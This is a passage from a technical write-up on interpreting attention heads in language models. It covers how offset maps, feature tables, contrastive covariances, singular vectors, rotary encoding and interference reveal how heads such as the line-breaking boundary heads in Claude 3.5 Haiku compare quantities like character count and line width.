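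Several count features were often active at once, with different strengths, which suggested a curve. This makes sense if the features mark points along a continuous path and the current count lies between them, but would be odd if each feature stood for a separate category. Gurnee and colleagues investigated the families of features for count, width and approaching line end, found the curves, and then examined the heads that connect the curves.

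The features narrowed the search, but dozens of them seemed vaguely related to newlines, and reading passages where they were active didn't make clear how they differed. Gurnee and colleagues understood the features only after testing them on synthetic text with controlled line widths.

Few researchers would think to train a probe for the number of characters left unused when a line ended, but one family of newline features responds to it. The model can use this number to predict the first word of the next line. If a line stopped 8 characters short of the limit, that word is probably at least 8 characters long, because a shorter one would have fitted.

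### A shift in a table of features

To look for an offset, a researcher can leave out the activations and score every count feature against every width feature. In this invented example, the feature directions lie 20 characters apart on the three circles used earlier, and the head shifts the count curve by +20:

| Count feature | Width 20 | Width 40 | Width 60 | Width 80 | Width 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
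| 20 | 0.81 | **3.00** | 0.81 | −1.31 | −0.31 |
| 40 | −1.31 | 0.81 | **3.00** | 0.81 | −1.31 |
| 60 | −0.31 | −1.31 | 0.81 | **3.00** | 0.81 |
| 80 | −0.19 | −0.31 | −1.31 | 0.81 | **3.00** |

The highest scores form a band one column to the right of the diagonal.

A shift smaller than half the spacing is harder to see because the highest score stays on the diagonal. If the head shifts by +6, the score is 2.76 on the diagonal, 1.79 one column to the right and −0.15 one column to the left. The unequal scores on either side are the sign of the shift, since an aligning head would score 0.81 on both. A parabola through the three scores peaks at about +5, close to the true offset.

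The table therefore shows offsets only coarsely. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the count features near 50 are centred about 10 characters apart, and their ranges widen at higher counts. A head with a constant offset could therefore produce a clear band beside the diagonal at low counts but only lopsided rows at high counts.

A feature table is also a long description of a simple operation. Ten count features and ten width features give 100 scores per head, while the geometric description requires only two curves and an offset. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra complexity a "complexity tax".

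Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, computed such tables for whole dictionaries in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They then applied the softmax to each row, because a raw score doesn't show how a key compares with the others. In Llama, the average scores were almost all negative, which makes no difference to attention. They called a feature a query specialist if its ten best keys received over 95% of its simulated attention in at least one head.

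Removing a flagged feature changed the head's actual attention far more than removing a comparable unflagged one, with median ratios from 43 to 2,161, so the tables predict real effects. But the simulated softmax treats every feature in the dictionary as a competing key of equal strength, which doesn't happen in any real text. The flag also doesn't depend on order, so a count feature could be flagged in an aligning head as easily as in a shifting one.

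### When one curve becomes many features

A researcher can see a band only after picking out the features that belong to the same curve and ordering them. A dictionary can make this difficult. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on points from a circle and found that they could slightly reduce their loss by covering the circle with more and more features. In a language model, this could use up features that would otherwise represent rarer things.

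This problem does not seem to have been severe for line breaking, since dictionaries of different sizes gave consistent count features. But the count feature that activates more strongly on lines about to end already depends on the line width, so its row in the table could peak at the wrong place.

Bhalla and colleagues group features without specifying the quantity in advance. They record which features are active together and fit an Ising model, a model from physics that assigns a coupling to every pair. The coupling is positive for features that often occur together and negative for features that rarely do. Both signs are informative, because neighbouring features on a curve tend to be active together while distant ones do not.

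In synthetic data, the resulting groups matched the true curves and surfaces. Bhalla and colleagues also used the method to find new structures in a language model, but they consider it unreliable because many features have mixed meanings. Grouping features this way and then scoring one group against another would be a reasonable first search for unknown quantities, but the groups would still need to be checked on controlled text.

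### Contrastive covariances

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compare pairs of tokens that match in some property with pairs that don't. This method doesn't use dictionaries.

Suppose that tokens vary in two independent properties, colour and size, and we want to know how a head matches colour. For each query q, we choose a key k⁺ of the same colour and a key k⁻ of a different colour. The two keys have the same size as each other. We then average over many such triplets:

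C⁺ = average of q k⁺ᵀ
C⁻ = average of q k⁻ᵀ
ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻

Each product q kᵀ is a table of every query coordinate multiplied by every key coordinate, and its diagonal sums to the dot product. ΔC is the average of these tables over query-key pairs whose colours match, minus the average over pairs whose colours differ. Size contributes equally to both averages and cancels, which leaves the part due to matching colours. A singular value decomposition of ΔC then gives the directions that carry colour in the queries and in the keys. Lee and colleagues estimate the number of dimensions by counting how many singular values, largest first, it takes for their squares to reach 99% of the total.

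The first tests of the method used small attention heads trained for the purpose. Each head had to pick one of 16 items by matching two hidden properties and then report the item's label. The heads reached 99% accuracy in most settings. When the head had enough dimensions for both properties, the method recovered the correct number of dimensions for each. When it didn't, the two properties occupied overlapping directions, and the method no longer separated them correctly.

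Lee and colleagues tested the directions by swapping the parts of the keys that lay in the recovered subspaces between the correct item and a randomly chosen one. Swapping the parts for both properties moved all the attention to the other item, while swapping the parts in random subspaces of the same size moved much less.

They then studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that select items from a list by category, or find which box an object is in:

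| Property | Prompts | Dimensions found |
|---|---|---|
| Category, such as fruit or animals | 2,000 | 1 per category |
| Position of the object–box pair in the list | 3,000 | usually 2 or 3 |
| Identity of the object | 3,000 | usually 9 or 10 |

Exchanging the category subspace (five dimensions for five categories) moved some but not all of the attention to items of the wrong category, so these heads also use something that the method missed. In the box task, exchanging position or identity alone moved some of the attention, and exchanging both moved most of it.

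Of these properties, position in the list is the most similar to a character count. Its values have an order, and the queries for each position line up with the keys for the same position in a space of only two or three dimensions. The heads therefore look like aligning heads, although Lee and colleagues did not measure offsets.

The method can also show how much of a score is unexplained. Lee and colleagues split each query into a part for position, a part for identity and a remainder, and calculated what each part adds to the score. If the position and identity subspaces overlap, the split depends on which one they remove first.

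Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher has to know what to look for before choosing the pairs for contrastive covariances. But the researcher only has to say which pairs match, not assign a number to every token, so they can test a vaguer guess with this method than with an offset map.

### Pairs that differ by a fixed amount

The same method might isolate a shift if the matching pairs differed by a set amount, such as a width 6 characters above the count. This is only a suggestion, since Lee and colleagues don't try it.

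Take a head that shifts a circle by d, so that the query for i is v(i + d) and the key for k is v(k). Choose pairs with k = i + m. If the values cover the circle evenly, then

C⁺ = ½ R(ω(d − m))

and C⁻ is zero if the non-matching keys are random. Both singular values are ½ whatever d and m are. The method would find the same two-dimensional space for an aligning head as for a shifting one, and a fixed difference between the pairs wouldn't change that.

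The diagonal of C⁺ is more useful. Its entries sum to the average score of the chosen pairs, cos(ω(d − m)), which is highest when m = d. The researcher would therefore have to repeat the calculation for many values of m and find the peak. For a head that shifts the three circles by +6, the average score would be 3.00 at m = 6, 2.76 at m = 0 and 2.08 at m = −6.

This average is the same as the average along one diagonal of an uncentred offset map, so it requires the same labels, but it allows better control over other factors. If the researcher makes the non-matching pairs by shuffling the matching ones within each document, both sets contain the same queries and keys, so the effects of a general preference for wide lines or a topic shared by the whole document would largely cancel. The documents would need lines of several lengths.

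### Competition and error

A large term for a pair of features doesn't guarantee attention, because other tokens may score higher. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms, including negative ones, for every token, but they have to look for the important competing tokens by hand.

Error terms are another limitation. Kamath and colleagues could not finish tracing how the model recognises a correct answer because errors hid the inputs from other tokens. If most of a score comes from error terms, the top pair of features may explain very little of it, so the error terms' share of the score is worth reporting along with the top pair.

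Researchers can test whether a pair of features matters by intervening on the features. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, it uses some heads that attend when a colour fits the object and others that attend when it doesn't. Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in only the queries of these heads. The first kind of head then attended less and the second kind more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

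The same edit would be a good test of the boundary heads. A researcher could replace the count feature for 35 to 50 characters with a neighbouring one in a boundary head's query only, then measure the head's attention to the newline. The model's output would be a poorer measure, because editing one head may not change it. In a different task, Kamath and colleagues had to edit 3% to 10% of heads to change the output. They needed to edit fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the other heads.

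### Checking a head on a wide range of text

A feature pair found on one prompt may be a small part of what a head does. HeadVis, a tool by Luger and colleagues, shows a head's attention on many passages, plots its queries, keys and outputs in a few dimensions, and computes query-key attributions for any two tokens.

For the line-width head that also handles years and split words, the three uses form separate clusters in these plots. An average over everything the head attends to would mix them, so an offset map for this head should use only newlines. By contrast, the plots for a head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions show a single cloud, and none of its most active examples are multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues think this head has one general use, finding content that the model is about to repeat, but they aren't certain.

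They reached this view partly by multiplying the "correct answer" feature by the head's key weights and looking for other features that ended up nearby. Several of these features were almost perpendicular to it in the residual stream. Doing the same with a width feature could reveal other quantities that a head treats as lengths, including ones a researcher had never thought to compare.

Tokens can also be a misleading guide to which features a head pairs. In one passage about Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A search limited to tokens obviously connected to places would have missed this, just as a search for line width would fail if it skipped the newlines.

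The public version of HeadVis covers all the heads in Gemma 3 1B and some in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a public tool that lists the top pairs of query and key features in Qwen3-1.7B. The tool analyses a replacement model, in which learned sparse components replace the original attention heads. An offset found there would be a good lead, but the researcher would still have to find it in the original model's heads.

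## What a head's weights can show without activations

The offset at which a head attends depends on both its query-key matrix and the curves on which the query and key tokens lie. Suppose a head's W_Q rotates vectors by 30 degrees and its W_K leaves them unchanged. If both tokens represent months on a circle, neighbouring months are 30 degrees apart, so the head attends to the next month. If both represent weekdays on a circle in the same plane, neighbouring days are 51.4 degrees apart, so the same rotation moves the query about 0.58 of a day, and the nearest weekday is the next one. If the months were arranged in the opposite direction around their circle, the same head would attend to the previous month.

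The curves come from activations. Gurnee and colleagues describe their offset maps as a "weights based analysis", but the maps multiply the weights by probes trained on activations. The weights alone can still narrow down which directions a head compares and how much its scores depend on token distance.

### Singular vectors as candidate features

A singular value decomposition writes W_QK as a sum of simple matrices:

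W_QK = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Apart from the factor 1/√d_head, the score is then the sum of the terms σₙ(x_q · uₙ)(vₙ · x_k). Each term depends on the attending token's component along uₙ and the attended token's component along vₙ. If these directions matched the features the model uses, the weights alone would give a short list of candidate feature pairs, at most one per head dimension.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, prove that this happens under certain conditions. They assume that each token's vector is a sum of feature directions, and that the head should attend when feature x₁ is at the attending token and y₁ is at the attended one. Training then has a single best solution:

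W_QK ∝ (Σ_X⁻¹x₁)(Σ_Y⁻¹y₁)ᵀ

Here Σ_X is the sum of xxᵀ over all features that can occur at the attending token, and Σ_Y is the same sum for the attended token. If the features spread equally in all directions, both sums are multiples of the identity matrix, and the singular vectors are exactly x₁ and y₁.

This also worked for many pairs at once in a toy model that learned its features and its head together. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to match, every matched feature lined up with a singular vector.

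Features in real models don't spread equally. A second theorem allows some unevenness, but its bound is informative only if the measure of unevenness is below about 0.11 for both tokens. Franco and colleagues measured values between 10 and 55 in GPT-2 Small, using sparse features as stand-ins for the true ones, so the theorem doesn't cover real models. But when they made the toy model's features about as uneven as GPT-2's, the average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. The alignment therefore seems to hold well beyond the range of the proof.

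Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, a few singular directions should account for that attention. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In Pythia-160M, one to four directions were typically enough for the heads they studied, and this number fell during training. When they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, the contributions were no longer concentrated in a few directions.

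This is the best evidence that a head's weights reveal meaningful directions. However, the largest contributions often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values, so a researcher who ranked directions by singular value would miss them. Finding which directions matter on a given text requires activations.

When a head acts on a curve, individual singular vectors can be meaningless. A head that rotates three circles without stretching them has six equal singular values, so the decomposition can return any set of axes in the six-dimensional space. The space itself would still be a useful place to start looking. On a single shared circle, the head's rotation turns each uₙ into vₙ. The weights therefore give the 30-degree rotation in the opening example, but not the number of months or days.

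### Symmetric and antisymmetric parts

O'Desky (2026), in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, split the query-key matrices of 9,512 heads in 14 models into symmetric and antisymmetric parts and measured the symmetric part's share of each matrix's squared size. For a random matrix, this share is about one half. Depending on the model, 76% to 99% of heads were above the random level.

It would be tempting to conclude that most heads align and few shift. But the share depends on where the two curves lie. On a shared circle with a period of 200, a rotation by ωd gives a symmetric share of cos²(ωd). Now suppose that the query curve lies in one plane and the key curve in a perpendicular plane. W_QK then consists of a single block M that connects the planes:

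W_QK = (0 M; 0 0)

If the only nonzero block of a query-key matrix is M, in an off-diagonal corner, its symmetric part has M/2 in that corner and Mᵀ/2 in the opposite one. The antisymmetric part is the same except for a minus sign in front of Mᵀ/2. The two parts therefore have the same norm for any M.

| Head | Symmetric share, shared circle | Symmetric share, perpendicular planes |
|---|---|---|
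| Aligning | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shifting by +5 | 0.976 | 0.5 |
| Counter-shifting by −5 | 0.976 | 0.5 |

When the planes are perpendicular, the symmetric share can't distinguish the three heads from each other or from a random matrix. Even on a shared circle, it doesn't give the direction of the shift, which depends on the sign of the antisymmetric part. (O'Desky writes the matrix with the keys first, which reverses that sign.) In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the probes for a count and for the same width have a cosine of at most about 0.25 in the residual stream. The two curves therefore overlap only slightly, so we could infer little about a boundary head's offset from its symmetric share.

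The share also reflects everything else the head does. O'Desky found a median effective rank of 48.5, so a curve in six dimensions is usually a small part of the matrix.

Some properties that look learned are built into the architecture. Migliarini found that 33 of the 64 largest eigenvalues of one GPT-2 head's symmetric part were negative, and suggested that this made the head suppress attention from a token to itself. O'Desky proves that if the head dimension is at most half the size of the residual stream, almost every query-key matrix has a symmetric part with equally many positive and negative eigenvalues. A roughly equal split between positive and negative eigenvalues is therefore no evidence about a particular head, although training affects their sizes. O'Desky says his measures help classify heads but don't identify what a head computes.

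The split is useful again when applied to the offset map instead of the matrix. The map's rows and columns both stand for numbers of characters, so swapping them makes sense even if the curves lie in different directions. The antisymmetric part of the map is zero for an ideal aligning head, and for a shifting head it is positive just to the right of the diagonal, where the width is slightly larger than the count. Computing the map requires the curves, and finding those requires activations.

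### How rotary encoding changes the matrix with distance

For models with rotary encoding, O'Desky analysed W_QᵀW_K without the rotation. Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, sets out how the rotation enters the score:

1. The head computes a query q = W_Q x_q and a key k = W_K x_k as usual.
2. It divides the coordinates of both into pairs. Pair n has its own speed, θₙ, and the speeds fall steadily from the first pair to the last.
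3. It turns each pair of the query by θₙ times the position of the attending token, and each pair of the key by θₙ times the position of the attended token.
4. It takes the dot product of the turned vectors.

Turning both vectors by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged, so only the distance between the tokens matters. If the attended token is s tokens back, and R is the rotation for one token, the head's matrix is

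W_QK(s) = W_Qᵀ R⁻ˢ W_K

This equals W_QᵀW_K only at s = 0, when a token attends to itself. For any other token, the head uses a different matrix.

Each pair contributes |q||k| cos(φ + θs) to the score, where |q| and |k| are the lengths of the query and the key within the pair, and φ is the angle between them before the rotation. Some heads use this to favour a particular token distance. In Phi-1, a small Microsoft language model, the heads that most use the fastest-rotating pair have queries and keys about one radian apart within that pair. The pair rotates by one radian per token, so Jonasson suggests that these heads select the previous token.

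For heads that compare other quantities, the rotation can change the offset. Suppose the count and the width lie on a circle with a period of 200 characters, and the head places this circle in a single rotary pair. One character is then 1.8 degrees. If the head's weights give an offset of d at distance zero, the score at distance s peaks at

k = i + d + θs/1.8°

The last term is the error from using W_QᵀW_K. It is negative if the values run around the pair in the opposite direction. The table gives the error's size in characters and, for each speed, how many of the 64 pairs in a head of the original Llama 3 are slower.

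| Turn per token | Slower pairs in Llama 3 | 10 tokens back | 40 tokens back | 100 tokens back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01° | 21 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.1° | 33 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| 1° | 44 | 5.6 | 22 | 56 |

The rotation can also distort a curve made of three circles. To slide the whole curve without changing its shape, it would have to turn the second circle twice as fast as the first, and the third three times as fast. Suppose instead that all three circles lie in pairs that turn by about 1 degree per token. At a distance of 40 tokens, the rotation moves the circles by 22, 11 and 7 characters, and the peak of the combined score moves by about 9.5 characters and becomes slightly lower. A head with an offset of −6 at distance zero would then have an offset of +3.5, so a map computed from W_QᵀW_K would give the wrong sign at that distance.

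The distance to the newline also grows as the line fills up. With four characters per token, the newline before the current line is about i/4 tokens back when the count is i. For a single circle in a pair that turns by 0.1 degrees per token, this distance adds 0.7 characters to the offset at a count of 50 and 2.1 at a count of 150. In a pair that turns by 1 degree per token, it adds 7 and 21. A head whose offset is constant at distance zero can therefore have an offset that grows with the count when the head runs on text, and the reverse is also possible.

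A researcher can include the rotation by multiplying the curves by W_Q and W_K, applying R⁻ˢ to the keys, and computing the map for several typical distances. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, instead move the rotation into the token vectors, so each head keeps a single matrix and needs only one singular value decomposition. This is exact if W_Q and W_K have full rank. But the vectors then depend on token position, so the researcher still needs to know how far apart the tokens are.

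One experiment gives some reason to expect a small error in heads that compare stored quantities. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, who call the experiment preliminary, added rotary encoding to their toy model, with contexts of 16 tokens. Feature pairs that the head had to match at any distance ended up in the slower rotary pairs, because a fast rotation would have made their scores rise and fall with distance. The same reasoning applies to a boundary head that needs the same offset on short and long lines, but nobody has published the corresponding measurement for boundary heads.

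### A measure of dependence on distance

A researcher can check from the weights alone whether a head needs several maps. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measures how much the query-key matrix changes with distance:

ρ = average over s of ‖W_QK(s) − W_QK(0)‖² / ‖W_QK(0)‖²

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and s takes the values 1, 2, 4 and so on up to the model's context length. If ρ is zero, the head's scores for any given input are the same at all of these distances.

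Bento compared each head's ρ with how strongly the head behaves as an induction head on repeated random text. Induction heads match content, so they should depend little on distance. The rank correlation was between −0.55 and −0.74 in four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. The ten strongest induction heads in each model were among the 30% of heads with the lowest ρ, and in TinyLlama-1.1B they were among the lowest 7%.

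This result is impressive for a number computed without any text, but many heads with a low ρ are not induction heads. Bento says that ρ measures a head's capacity to use distance, not whether the head uses it. A head with a high ρ can still ignore distance if its inputs lie mostly outside the fast rotary pairs.

Bento also used ρ to choose heads for YaRN, a method that adjusts rotary encoding for longer texts. Applying YaRN to every head of Mistral-7B raised its perplexity on short texts from 7.63 to 19.37. Applying it only to the half with the highest ρ raised it to 12.92. Bento did not test a random half, so the smaller increase may come from changing fewer heads.

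For offset maps, a low ρ suggests that one map at distance zero is enough, but it doesn't guarantee this, because ρ covers the whole matrix and the curves take up only a few dimensions. Comparing the map at distance zero with the map at 40 tokens tests those dimensions directly.

### Normalisation and biases

Most models normalise the residual vector before attention by dividing it by its overall size and then multiplying each coordinate by a learned gain. The gains are fixed, so a researcher can build them into W_Q and W_K, but the division depends on everything in the token's vector, including content unrelated to the quantity. Liu and Deng normalise each sparse feature on its own before passing it through a head's weights, though they acknowledge that the model normalises the whole vector.

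At the attending token, the division in the normalisation step scales every score in a row by the same factor. This can't move the row's peak, but it changes how sharply the head attends. If a newline scores 3 points above a single competing token, it gets 95% of the attention. If unrelated content at the attending token halves both scores, the newline's share falls to 82%. At the attended tokens, each key has its own factor, so the division can move the peak, just as differences in key length can. Averaging vectors recorded after normalisation includes the typical factor for each value, but this requires activations.

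Some models also add bias vectors, b_Q and b_K, to the queries and keys. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, multiply out the result:

(W_Q x_q + b_Q) · (W_K x_k + b_K) = x_qᵀW_QK x_k + (W_Q x_q) · b_K + b_Q · (W_K x_k) + b_Q · b_K

W_QK supplies only the first term. Without rotary encoding, the two terms with b_K are the same for every key, so they cancel in the softmax. The remaining term, b_Q · (W_K x_k), raises the scores of the same keys whatever the attending token contains. It shifts every row's peak towards the same width, as a constant vector left over in the queries would.

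With rotary encoding, the terms with b_K no longer cancel, because they also depend on token distance. The last one depends only on this distance, so it favors the same distances for all tokens.

Biases are weights too, so they limit only an analysis that uses W_QK alone. Ahmad and colleagues put all four terms into one larger matrix by adding a coordinate with the value 1 to every token vector. This matrix gives the complete score in a model without rotary encoding. Of the three models that Jonasson studied, Phi-1 has these biases, but Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite don't, so the problem doesn't arise for them.

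### Competition and interference

The softmax makes a newline's share of attention depend on the scores of all the other tokens the head can attend to, and an offset map doesn't include those tokens. In one head of Phi-1, Jonasson found a slow rotary pair in which only two of more than 800 keys had a positive dot product with the average query. These were the keys of the end-of-text marker and the first newline, and both tokens received a large share of the attention. A newline can therefore attract attention because it is the first in the text, whatever the width of its line.

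Competition between tokens also affects which directions seem important. Franco, Rohr and colleagues trace which earlier parts of a model cause a head to attend to a token. A previous version of their method used a linear approximation to attention. The new version takes competing tokens into account by removing candidate causes until the attention weight itself falls below a threshold. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, the average trace shrank from 639 connections to 154 in GPT-2 Small, and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma 2 2B. The new version also defines the candidates more narrowly, so accounting for competition may explain only part of the reduction.

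The boundary heads are the best evidence against this objection. Gurnee and colleagues predicted from the weights and the probes that the heads would respond most at different but overlapping distances from the end of the line, and their measurements on text confirmed this.

Interference is a problem for searches that start from features. A model has more features than dimensions, so the directions of unrelated features overlap, and a table of feature scores contains non-zero entries that serve no purpose, called interference weights. Suppose a head has 128 dimensions, and we compare one query feature with 30,000 unrelated key features in random directions. The cosines would typically be about 0.09 in size, but the largest would be about 0.35. A researcher who sorted the table by size could mistake the largest one for something the head had learned.

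Such a pair does no harm in the model if the two features never occur in the same text. The weights don't show which features occur together, so checking this requires activations. Interference can also affect what a head does. When Franco, Loughridge and Crovella gave a toy head more feature pairs to match than it had dimensions, the head put the least important pairs on the same singular direction, so it could match a feature from one pair with a feature from another.

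Gurnee and colleagues note that the ringing in an offset map is also a form of interference. Counts and widths do occur together, so these weaker bands affect real scores, although the softmax makes them mostly harmless. The order of values along a curve also helps separate signal from interference, because random overlaps between features would not line up in a band beside the diagonal. This is one reason an offset map is more convincing than a single high-scoring pair.

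### Heads whose role changes with the text

A head with fixed weights can do different things on different texts. Ahmad and colleagues found that heads previously known for a single function, such as copying a name to the output, combine several overlapping functions along different singular directions. Franco, Rohr and colleagues found that models reuse many of the same heads for the Mary-and-John task in several languages, but the heads often respond to different directions in each language. An offset therefore describes only what a head does when its inputs lie on the two curves.

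In one example, Gurnee and colleagues looked at how the heads that count characters for line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku behave on other kinds of text. Some of these heads normally attend from one newline to the previous newline, which helps the model measure the width of a line. In code diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file, they attend from a newline to "@@" instead. This makes sense because "@@" marks a place from which the model might start counting.

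When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, which is ordinary prose, the heads attended to "@@" as well as to the previous newline. This disrupted the model's newline prediction. The researchers compared the effect to a visual illusion in which a misleading cue changes the apparent length of a line.

To test whether any odd characters would do the same, they inserted 180 different two-character sequences at the same places. Most had a moderate effect, and a newline usually remained the most likely next token. The few that severely disrupted the prediction mostly looked like code or delimiters, including ">>", "}}" and "||". In general, sequences that drew more attention from the counting heads disrupted the prediction more.

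The illusion also appeared when the model had to pick the shorter of two lines. If the text after the "@@" was longer than the other line, the model picked the other line. This suggests that the model measures the marked line from the "@@".

These heads supply the line width to the boundary heads, so a mistake in the width can change where the boundary heads attend. Suppose a line is 50 characters long but the model measures only the last 30. A boundary head with an offset of +6 would then attend most at a count of 24 instead of 44, even though its weights and offset are unchanged.

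The counting heads' response to "@@" is in their weights, so in principle a researcher could have found it there by multiplying the vector for "@@" by each head's W_K and comparing the result with the head's query at a newline. But nobody would think to try "@@" in particular, and trying every token would produce many high scores from interference. It was easier to look at what the heads attend to on a wide range of text.

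Activations from a single kind of prompt can mislead in a similar way. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested attention heads that seemed to perform particular calculations in three models. Switching off five heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct damaged its answers to questions about adding and subtracting clock times. Restoring the leading head's normal activations on the same prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

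That head seemed to select the operation. But when Quirke copied its activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the first prompt's answer rose by 1.21, compared with 1.34 when both prompts asked for the same operation. The activations therefore carried general context, not a specific instruction to add. For a shifting head, the corresponding test is whether the offset measured on wrapped prose also predicts its attention in tables, code comments and emails.
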